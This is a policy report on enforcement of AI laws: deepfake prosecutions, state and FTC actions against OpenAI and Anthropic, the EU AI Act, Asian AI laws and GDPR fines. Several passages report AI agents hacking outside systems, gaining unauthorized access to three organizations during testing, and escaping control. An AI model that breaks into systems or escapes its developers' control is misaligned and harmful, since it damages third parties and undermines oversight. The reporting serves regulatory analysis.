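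The two men charged in New York face at most two years in prison each. Prosecutors allege that Shannon published at least 360 albums of fakes depicting about 90 women, and that Hernandez published about 113 albums depicting about 50, according to the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. Both men are presumed innocent. The charges cover albums posted since about May 19, 2025, the day the ban took effect, about a year before the arrests.

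The Act also lets the government take property used to commit a violation, which helps when a site's operators live abroad. In June 2026, federal authorities seized two domains that had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images and videos of women, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Prosecutors called it the first domain seizure under the Act. The authorities needed a warrant but no conviction. Italian police had alerted the American authorities, and French police arrested a man in Nice whom they accused of helping to run the site CFAKE, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

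### Warning letters to "nudify" companies

The part of the Act that binds online platforms has led to warnings but no known lawsuit or fine. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, began enforcing the 48-hour removal rule on May 19, 2026. The FTC (2026) also opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore a valid removal request or provide no way to submit one.

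The FTC then wrote to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. It warned them that they appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal, and that penalties could reach $53,088 per violation. The letters are not a formal finding, according to the FTC's template for them.

A warning letter takes the agency little effort. It may be enough for a company that overlooked the rule, but it is less likely to deter one whose whole business is making nude images of people without their consent.

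### A lawsuit over a Johnny Cash sound-alike

Johnny Cash's estate filed the first lawsuit under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, suing Coca-Cola over a football advertisement that began airing in August 2025. The estate alleges that the company's ad agency hired a tribute singer to sound as much like Cash as possible, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Johnny Cash estate hits Coca-Cola with ELVIS Act lawsuit*. The estate doesn't claim that anyone used generative AI, according to The Licensing Letter.

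Although a human sang in this advertisement, the estate can use the Act because its definition of a voice covers any sound, real or simulated, that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual." Patterson Intellectual Property Law's *From Graceland to Capitol Hill* reports that courts issued no opinions on the Act in its first year. A ruling on what "readily identifiable" means would therefore also matter to companies that clone voices with AI.

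Two voice actors have used older law against an AI company. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage say that employees of Lovo, which sells AI voice-overs, hired them through the freelancing site Fiverr and that the company then sold clones of their voices. A federal judge let them pursue claims for breach of contract and for violating their right of publicity, which is the right to control commercial use of one's identity. The judge dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025).

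### Three laws with no known case

Utah's law on mental health chatbots, HB 452, has been in force the longest of the three. The Utah Legislature (2025) gave the state's Division of Consumer Protection the power to enforce it by fining suppliers or going to court. Some breaches would be easy to find. For example, an official could check in a few minutes whether a chatbot discloses that it is AI when a user asks, as the law requires.

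The division's director, Katie Hass, has invited consumers who feel deceived by a chatbot to file a report, according to KSL's *Utah lawmakers bolster AI consumer protection laws*. But someone who believes she is talking to a human therapist has no reason to complain, so the division would have to test chatbots itself.

Illinois bans companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional provides it. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate any suspected violation, and each confirmed violation leads to a fine, according to IDFPR (2025). No fines are known after 16 months, which could mean that companies have complied or left the state, or that the department has done little to look for violations.

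California's SB 243 leaves enforcement to injured people, who could easily need more than 11 months to connect an injury to a violation and find a lawyer.

Suits under SB 243 may become easier to bring after July 2027, when operators must start reporting how often they referred users to crisis services in the previous year, according to the Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots*. They must also publish the figures. If a large operator reported no referrals, a lawyer would have good reason to ask whether its suicide protocol worked. But operators could argue that the law requires them to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods" without naming any.

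### State laws on deepfakes

It is unclear whether prosecutors use state criminal laws on deepfakes more often than officials use AI laws against companies. There are reasons to expect they do: states have passed many more laws on deepfakes, any local prosecutor may be able to bring a case, and a victim who finds a fake of herself online knows something is wrong. But experts told Michigan Public that these cases are increasingly difficult to prosecute.

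Election deepfake laws are also open to constitutional challenge, and a court struck down California's AB 2839 on those grounds. Even a large number of sexual deepfake prosecutions would be little evidence of how well states enforce the rules for AI companies.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Four of the 10 counts in its complaint allege unfair or deceptive trade practices. The others are for negligence (two), product liability (two), public nuisance (one) and fraudulent misrepresentation (one). The complaint also names OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman as a defendant, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

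The state alleges that ChatGPT can cause addiction and contribute to suicide and violence, and that OpenAI didn't adequately warn the public. It cites an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a student killed two people and wounded six. Court documents showed more than 270 messages between the gunman and ChatGPT, which the state alleges covered weapons, timing and campus locations.

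Florida asked for civil penalties and an order to stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. By late September the state was also asking the court to bar the company from developing new models, according to a Reuters report that Zweifel-Keegan cites.

OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the suit. It has denied wrongdoing in similar cases, saying that safety is a priority and that it has trained ChatGPT to respond better to signs of distress.

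The product liability counts are the most ambitious. Product liability law can require a company to pay damages for harm caused by a defective product. Courts developed these rules for physical goods, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a service or a form of protected speech. If Florida wins on this point, people injured after using other chatbots could use Florida's argument. The suit may also have hurt OpenAI before any ruling, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and would have had to tell investors about the case.

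### Eight more states sue

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the states coordinated the suits but filed separately so local juries could hear them.

The central claim is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing and letting harm to minors spread. Arizona's complaint is a good guide to the rest. It alleges that OpenAI:

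- made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers and human oversight
- hid design features, such as flattery and humanlike behavior, that make users dependent
- sold an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks
- offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice
- failed to secure its testing environments, which led to hacking by its AI systems that it concealed from consumers

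Some states added claims under other laws. Arkansas alleges negligence, defective design and violations of its law on children's online privacy. Montana used its general privacy law, which restricts design features that keep minors online longer. Iowa emphasized harm to older residents, which can increase penalties.

The states want civil penalties, data deletion and injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts specific safeguards. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026).

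### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC is also using an old law that gives it general power over unfair and deceptive practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had confirmed demanding evidence from both companies in an investigation that began that summer. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to an Axios report that Zweifel-Keegan quotes.

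Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios (October 2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law in this investigation, but Anthropic seems to have more to worry about from it than from most of the fines in enacted AI laws.

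### Earlier cases under older laws

States used consumer law against AI companies before most of the laws on the chart took effect. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff. The state alleged that Pieces had exaggerated the software's accuracy. Pieces denied this and paid no fine, but it agreed to explain its accuracy figures and warn customers about harmful uses.

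In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI. The state alleges that the company misled parents and minors, and that children could easily get around its age limits and content filters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. The complaint refers to the suicides of two users, aged 13 and 14.

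Pennsylvania has also taken action against Character.AI, using existing laws rather than a new statute like the one Illinois passed to deal with AI therapists. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke considers the action a landmark in the policing of AI products that pose as licensed professionals, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026).

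### Do older laws make AI laws redundant?

These cases could mean that states don't need AI laws. A single consumer protection complaint can cover children's safety, bad medical advice and hacking by AI agents, while most AI laws cover only one product or use. The remedies can also be stronger. An order halting the testing of new models would hurt OpenAI far more than the $15,000 a day that New York can seek from the operator of an AI companion. Older laws also already apply, so officials don't have to wait for a start date the legislature may postpone.

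But most of the states that sued OpenAI had little or no AI law they could have used instead. Florida has no law on the Forum's chart. Of the eight states that sued in October, only Arkansas and Montana have one. Arkansas's law covers who owns AI output and Montana's covers critical infrastructure, so neither has much to do with ChatGPT's effects on users. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska passed chatbot laws in 2026, but only Iowa's was in force when they sued, and new laws usually don't apply to earlier conduct. The suits therefore show that officials will sue under other laws when they lack a suitable AI law, but not that they would ignore a suitable one if they had it.

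It is also too early to say whether older laws work against large AI companies. No state suit against OpenAI, including California's, has led to a known judgment or settlement, and the product liability claims in particular could fail. Pieces settled, but it was a much smaller company, and it was accused of making specific accuracy claims that were relatively easy to check.

Defenders of AI laws can also argue that older laws apply only after someone is harmed, which is partly right. Florida sued about 14 months after the shooting it cites, too late to help the victims. Consumer protection law doesn't always require an injury, and the FTC can act against a practice that is likely to cause one. But officials often learn that a product is dangerous only when someone gets hurt, and it is harder to accuse a company of deception if it makes no promises about safety.

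The better argument for AI laws is that they impose specific duties that older laws don't. No general statute clearly requires a developer to summarize its training data or a website to remove an intimate image within 48 hours. Specific duties are also easier to check. For example, FTC staff can visit a website to see whether it has a removal form.

Specific laws can also add monetary penalties. In its letters to the "nudify" companies, the FTC mentions court orders for unfair or deceptive practices, but it ties the $53,088 penalty to violations of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. If any of the 12 companies still has no removal process, the agency could test the penalty in court against that company.

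## How strong are AI penalties in the European Union and Asia?

The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual sales. For a large company, that is far more than any law on the Future of Privacy Forum's chart allows. But no fine under the Act is publicly known, and many of its duties don't apply yet. South Korea's AI law sets low fines, which the government has promised not to impose for at least a year. Japan's AI law has no fines, and China mostly orders companies to remove content and products.

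### Fines by type of breach

The Act sets two limits on fines for each type of breach, one in euros and one as a percentage of the previous year's turnover. The higher limit normally applies.

| Breach | Maximum fine | Maximum for a company with €10 billion in turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Selling or using AI for a banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €700 million |
| Breaking most other rules on AI systems, such as those on transparency and high-risk uses | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |
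| Giving authorities false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €100 million |
| Breaking the rules on general-purpose AI models | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many tasks. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that a 3% fine on Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

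For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the fixed sum is usually the higher limit. If turnover is €300 million, for example, 3% is €9 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million, or 5% of turnover. For small companies that break the rules on AI systems, the lower of the two limits applies.

These limits let a regulator seek a large sum without counting violations, which it would have to do under California's Unfair Competition Law. Even a 1% chance of a €300 million fine is an expected penalty of €3 million, more than the $1 million that California can seek for one violation of SB 53. The real expected penalty is lower because the Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum.

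Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for model developers that withhold information or refuse to let officials evaluate a model. Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, sets the maximum at 3% for those breaches too. If the fine for refusing to cooperate were much smaller than the fine for a serious violation, a developer could save money by refusing in order to hide one.

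The banned practices include using AI to manipulate people or to score them unfairly in ways that threaten their rights. In July 2026, the EU added AI systems that produce images of child sexual abuse or intimate images of people without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans tools built for this purpose, as well as tools that can foreseeably be misused for it and whose providers have no reasonable safeguards. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't ban such tools.

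### Who enforces the Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the office also covers AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities cover most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

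If ChatGPT failed to tell users they were dealing with AI, the AI Office would handle the case, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its model. If a French company built a customer service chatbot on the same model and made the same mistake, the case would go to a French authority.

National authorities have strong powers on paper. They can demand a provider's documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose fines, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them without having to show that they were harmed.

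### Many countries have no complete set of authorities

The 27 member states had until August 2, 2025, to appoint two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority investigates AI systems and punishes violations, while a notifying authority oversees the organizations that certify high-risk systems. By June 17, 2026, nine states had appointed both, according to a count by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Another 12 had appointed one or had announced or proposed their choices, and six had appointed neither.

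France and Germany, the EU's two largest economies, were in the middle group. Germany's cabinet had approved a bill in February, but both houses of parliament still had to pass it. The six countries with no authority were Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

In March, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found a similar number, but for single points of contact, the authorities that deal with the public and with other governments. Only eight states appeared on the Commission's list of these contacts, and three of them were still awaiting a final national decision. The list also omitted Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which the Future of Life Institute counts as having appointed both authorities. Denmark's law had been in force since August 2025, so the Commission's list was probably out of date.

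A missing authority is a more basic problem than New York City's weak enforcement, because a person who suspects a violation may have no office to complain to. The Commission can take a member state to court for failing to appoint an authority, but that is too slow to help anyone with a complaint now.

### Postponed duties

The July 2026 amendment also postponed several duties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists the new dates.

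| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

The amendment gives companies more time to comply. Its preamble cites two main reasons for the changes: the technical standards explaining how to comply were late, and member states missed their own deadline for setting up national authorities.

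The high-risk rules are the part of the Act most similar to Colorado's law and New York City's audit requirement. European employers won't have to follow them for hiring software until more than four years after New York City began enforcing its law.

The amendment left the rules on general-purpose models in place. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

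### What the AI Office can do

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to use four formal powers against developers of general-purpose models:

- **Request information.** It can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and safety reports.
- **Evaluate a model.** If the documents aren't enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can require access to the source code.
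- **Order changes.** It can tell a developer to comply or reduce a risk. In extreme cases, it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.
- **Impose fines.** The Commission decides on these directly, without going through a national regulator.

The AI Office's power to evaluate models is stronger than any power in the American laws covered so far. The office can demand the kind of access that outside researchers lacked when they investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

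But according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and use formal powers when talks are not enough. A developer can also offer commitments to address a serious risk. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter without a fine.

This resembles the cure period in Texas, except that the Commission can refuse an offer it considers too weak. The public may learn little about the informal talks.

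Developers also have a reason to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out ways to meet the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission has said it will place more trust in signatories and that developers that haven't signed, such as Meta, can expect more requests for information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code.

Staffing may limit how often the office uses its stronger powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people a few days before enforcement began. Christoph cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists.

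The office has set up a complaint form and a confidential whistleblower channel to help it find violations. The whistleblower channel may be more useful for frontier models.

### The first requests for information

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name the companies.

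Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they would stop a person or an AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release.

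The AI Act, like California's AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Euractiv reported that many developers had published only sketchy information or none. The Commission wrote to companies that hadn't published the summary or had ignored its informal questions about copyright. If a company doesn't answer a formal request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not replying.

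AB 2013 has no such procedure and names no agency that would request a missing summary. The European requests are therefore evidence that naming an enforcer makes a difference, even though nobody has paid a fine.

### Possible investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission is also considering what to do about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and a similar case at Anthropic. The companies disclosed these incidents in July 2026, and Anthropic said its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during testing.

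In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said developers needed to get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, the Commission sent both companies requests for information about the incidents.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Some websites have reported fines under the AI Act, but those reports don't trace back to any official decision.

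It isn't clear that the Act covers these incidents, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped while the companies were testing them. But developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks, which the Commission says include loss of control and cyberattacks. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

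The companies might also point out that both incidents happened before August 2, when the Commission gained the power to fine them. The Commission could reply that the duty to manage risks already applied. A ruling for the companies on the research exemption would matter more in the long run, because it would prevent the Commission from imposing the Act's largest penalties for model developers for some of the most damaging incidents before a model's release.

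### How long the first fine may take

The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms. The Commission enforces it directly against the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of turnover. The law's duties began to apply to those platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against X (formerly Twitter), that December. In January 2024 it sent information requests to 17 companies, including Amazon, Apple and Meta, according to The Star's *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024).

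The Commission issued the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025. That was about 27 months after the duties began and two years after it opened proceedings. If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, it would issue a fine around the start of 2029.

The AI Office may be slower than the DSA team. Christoph notes that the DSA team had more staff and could draw on years of experience in competition cases, while few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models. But an AI case could be quicker if it concerned a simple duty. The Commission fined X over misleading account verification, a poor archive of advertisements and restrictions on researchers' access to data, all of which outsiders could observe. If the AI Office follows that pattern, a developer that never published its training data summary would be a more likely first target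 than one whose agent escaped.

Christoph argues that the early DSA cases changed platforms' behavior long before any fine, because companies saw that the Commission was willing to investigate. This is plausible, since an investigation burdens a company even without a fine, but the article gives no measure of how much behavior changed.

### South Korea's low fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems used in fields such as health care where mistakes can do serious harm, and "high-performance" AI, defined partly by a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. Companies must label some AI-generated content, and certain foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026).

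The maximum fine under South Korea's AI law is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Companies can be fined for not telling users they are dealing with AI, not appointing a required representative, or disobeying an order from the Ministry of Science and ICT. A developer that breaks the safety rules for high-performance models can therefore be fined only if it also ignores an order to fix the problem, which in effect gives it a period of no fixed length to comply.

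The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year for fines, so companies face little risk from the law before late January 2027. Even after that, a $20,000 fine is trivial for a large AI company. Colorado's maximum is also $20,000, but Colorado can charge it for each violation. Public orders from the ministry might still embarrass a company into complying, and a foreign developer that wants to keep selling in South Korea has reason to stay on good terms with the government.

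### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full force since September 2025, has no fines or criminal penalties for private companies. Prabhakar and colleagues explain that the government can ask companies for information, give them guidance and publicly disclose that they have not complied.

Disclosure can deter a company that depends on public trust or government contracts, but it is unlikely to stop one that doesn't, such as the operator of an anonymous deepfake site. Although Japan's AI law has no penalties, harmful uses of AI can still lead to prosecution or lawsuits under older laws, including those on copyright and defamation.

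### Removals and campaigns in China

China has no single AI law. It regulates AI services for the public through several sets of rules, including 2023 measures on generative AI that cover training data, security assessments and content. Since September 2025, companies have also had to put visible labels and hidden markers on specified kinds of AI-generated content.

The 2023 measures set no fines of their own. Under Article 21, regulators must use the penalties in older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, much as California uses penalties from its Unfair Competition Law. If those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticize the company publicly or order it to fix the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the violation is serious.

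Much of the visible enforcement comes in campaigns, in which officials spend a few months looking for one kind of violation across the internet. In April 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against the misuse of AI. In June it announced that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and chatbots, and removed about 960,000 pieces of content.

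No American or European regulator is known to have acted against AI products on that scale. Chinese officials don't wait for complaints or need a court's permission to take down an app, so they are much more likely to act on a violation they notice. But the totals come from the regulator itself and combine very different things, from tools for making fake nudes to content that the government considers harmful to public order. They measure how active the censors and inspectors are, and give little evidence of whether developers of advanced models manage serious risks. Prabhakar and colleagues add that more information about enforcement in China is public for some sectors than for others.

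### Scoring enforceability

The framework by Prabhakar and colleagues is meant to compare such different systems on one scale. It covers policies up to August 15, 2026, in the EU, China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Evaluators would score each country's set of AI policies from 1 (no relevant provision) to 5 (a detailed one) on questions grouped under 25 criteria.

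The enforceability criterion covers whether a rule is legally binding, how officials can detect a violation, what corrections and sanctions they can impose, and how a company can seek a review. If evaluators can't answer a question from public documents, they mark it "not scorable" rather than 1, so that a country doesn't lose points just because its rules are hard to find or translate.

The researchers have not yet scored any country in full. Their one example scores only legal force, giving 5 points each to the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act and 2 to Singapore's voluntary guidance. The EU and South Korean laws get the same score even though the first can cost Alphabet €9 billion and the second about $20,000. The researchers say this score measures only whether the rules are binding, and that even a high total would not show that anyone enforces them.

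Weak enforcement would also barely lower a country's total score. By default, each of the framework's five categories counts for a fifth of the total, and enforceability is one of six criteria in its category, so it counts for one-thirtieth. A country that dropped from 5 to 1 on enforceability would lose only 0.13 points overall.

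## What does the record of privacy law show?

The first prominent fines or settlements under European and American state privacy laws came roughly three to 15 years after enactment. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, so regulators have had far longer to enforce it than most AI laws. They have announced about €7 billion in fines, but courts have annulled or are still reviewing about two-thirds of that sum. American states have brought fewer cases, and the amounts have been much smaller, with some large exceptions in Texas.

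### Eight years of European fines

The GDPR governs how organizations collect and use personal data. Each country has its own regulator, which can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. The law firm DLA Piper adds up the published fines each January, and its survey years start in late January.

| Period | Fines announced |
|---|---|
| May 2018 to January 2020 | About €0.1 billion |
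| 2020 | €0.16 billion |
| 2021 | €1.1 billion |
| 2022 | €1.56 billion |
| 2023 | €1.78 billion |
| 2024 | €1.2 billion |
| 2025 | €1.2 billion |
| Total | €7.1 billion |

The total and the 2025 figure come from DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), and the 2024 figure comes from DLA Piper (2025). The 2022 and 2023 figures come from DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2024), which took account of successful appeals. The 2020 and 2021 figures come from a DLA Piper release that AmCham Romania reposted. The first row is the total minus the other years.

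GDPR fines were small for almost three years. Then two fines, €746 million against Amazon in Luxembourg and €225 million against WhatsApp in Ireland, made up nearly 90% of the 2021 total.

A few countries still impose most of the fines by value. EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the board that brings together Europe's privacy regulators, lists 2,161 fines for 2025, worth €1.16 billion. Ireland and France issued 4% of the fines, which made up 88% of the total value, although the French figure may include fines under a separate law on cookies. One Irish fine of €530 million, against TikTok for sending Europeans' data to China, made up almost half of the total value. Slovakia issued the most fines, 542, and they averaged about €865.

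A few companies also account for most of the money. The published fines in the law firm CMS's database totaled €6.11 billion in March 2026. The ten largest add up to €4.2 billion, or 69% of that total, according to CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026). Six of the ten are against Meta or its subsidiary WhatsApp, and those six make up 45% of the total.

Ireland issued nine of the ten because of the "one-stop shop" rule. When a company handles data across the EU, the regulator in the country of its main European establishment takes the lead, and Meta, Google, TikTok and many others have theirs in Dublin.

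### How many cases end in a fine

Few cases lead to a fine. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculates that regulators imposed a fine in 1.3% of their cases from 2018 to 2023, counting both complaints and investigations they started themselves. The rate ranged from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands, and Ireland's was 0.26%.

noyb is an Austrian group that campaigns for stricter enforcement and files many complaints itself. Its figure doesn't mean that regulators ignored the other 98.7% of cases. Some complaints are baseless, and in others a regulator may issue a reprimand or get the company to hand over a customer's data, which may be all the customer wanted. But the number of cases is also growing faster than regulators can handle them. The Irish regulator received 16,160 new cases in 2025 and concluded 11,734, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026).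 It issued four fines that year.

Fines may influence companies that never receive one. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said a fine against their own company would push its decision-makers toward compliance, and 61.5% said fines against other organizations would have an effect. These are the opinions of people whose jobs depend on companies taking privacy seriously, so the true effect may be smaller.

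### How much regulators collect

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has collected about €20 million of the €4.04 billion in fines it has imposed, or about half of one percent, according to its list *Fines*, last updated in April 2026. A single €17 million payment by Meta makes up most of the money collected.

By number, the regulator has collected most of the fines on the list (21 of 35), mainly from public bodies, banks and other domestic organizations that didn't contest them. Twelve are under appeal, including every fine above €17 million. Under Irish law, nobody has to pay until a court confirms the fine, and the regulator can't collect while an appeal is pending. WhatsApp's appeal against its 2021 fine was still pending almost five years later.

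Those Irish appeals cover €4.02 billion. With the Amazon fine, which a court has annulled, the total is €4.76 billion, or 67% of all the GDPR fines that DLA Piper counted. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, reported an estimate that courts have annulled or are reviewing nearly 40%, which must be too low because the Irish appeals alone make up 57%.

A large company benefits a lot from delaying payment of a fine. If it can earn 5% a year on its money and owes no interest on the fine, paying five years late reduces the real cost by about a fifth. The appeal may also succeed.

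In 2021 Luxembourg's privacy regulator, the CNPD, fined Amazon for using customers' data to target advertisements without a valid legal basis. In March 2026 the country's Administrative Court upheld most of that decision but annulled the fine, because the regulator hadn't examined whether Amazon was at least negligent, as a later ruling by the EU's top court required. The regulator must now reconsider the penalty. But Amazon had already changed its practices to comply with the regulator's order, according to CNPD (2026). The regulator has an interest in describing the case as a success, but the court also found that Amazon had complied. An order can therefore change a company's practices even when the state collects no fine.

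### Italy's case against OpenAI

European regulators have used the GDPR against AI companies several times, with poor results. In late 2024, Italy's regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists the alleged violations. The Garante said OpenAI had:

- failed to report a data breach in March 2023, which let some users see the titles of other people's conversations
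- trained its models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis for doing so
- given people too little information about how it used their data
- launched ChatGPT without a way to check users' ages
- failed to run a public information campaign that the Garante had ordered

The court annulled the fine in March 2026 because of the one-stop-shop rule, without deciding whether any of this was true. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so any national regulator could act. In February 2024, while the Garante's case was still open, the Irish regulator recognized a Dublin subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment. The court held that the Garante lost its authority at that point and should have sent the case to Ireland, as other regulators did with theirs. It didn't examine OpenAI's nine other objections.

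Christakis and Monga's *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) argues that the ruling leaves a gap. The court said Italy had lost the case, but not that Ireland had gained power over what OpenAI did before February 2024. If Ireland has no such power, nobody can punish OpenAI for its conduct during ChatGPT's launch period. Another company could launch without a European office, wait to see who investigates, and then set up a subsidiary in the country whose regulator it prefers. A single judge in a court of first instance made the ruling, so a higher court could still close the gap.

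The EU's AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models because the European Commission enforces those rules itself, so a company can't change its regulator by opening an office in Ireland.

The same court had suspended the fine in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), so it had little practical effect even before the ruling. Italy also fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025, although some accounts call the suspended fine the only GDPR fine on a generative AI company.

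### Fines that Clearview AI has not paid

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photos from the internet and built a search engine that identifies people by their faces. Its customers are mainly police forces. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France fined it another €5.2 million for ignoring an order to stop. Britain's regulator fined it £7.5 million, which Clearview challenged in court.

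The fines from the four EU countries total about €96 million, and Clearview isn't known to have paid any of it. The company says European law doesn't apply to it, and it has no office in the EU, so regulators have no local bank account or property to seize. Their orders to delete Europeans' photos are equally hard to enforce. A large AI developer is less able to ignore European regulators, because they could block its product and cut off its revenue from European customers. Enforcement is more likely to fail against small companies that sell harmful tools online from abroad.

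### State privacy laws in the United States

By the start of 2026, 19 American states had passed comprehensive privacy laws, or 20 counting Florida's, which mostly covers very large companies. These laws typically let people see and delete the data a company holds about them and opt out of its sale. Only public officials can enforce these laws, except in California, where individuals can also sue over certain data breaches.

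California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in June 2018, and it took effect in January 2020. The attorney general announced the first public settlement in August 2022, when the cosmetics chain Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. The state had alleged that Sephora sold customers' data without telling them and ignored a browser setting that signals an opt-out.

Officials were enforcing the law well before that case. The law originally had a 30-day cure period, and the attorney general reported in July 2021 that 75% of the companies that received a notice had fixed the violation in time. Sephora was in court because it hadn't. A count of public cases in early 2022 would not have included any of these notices or the fixes that followed.

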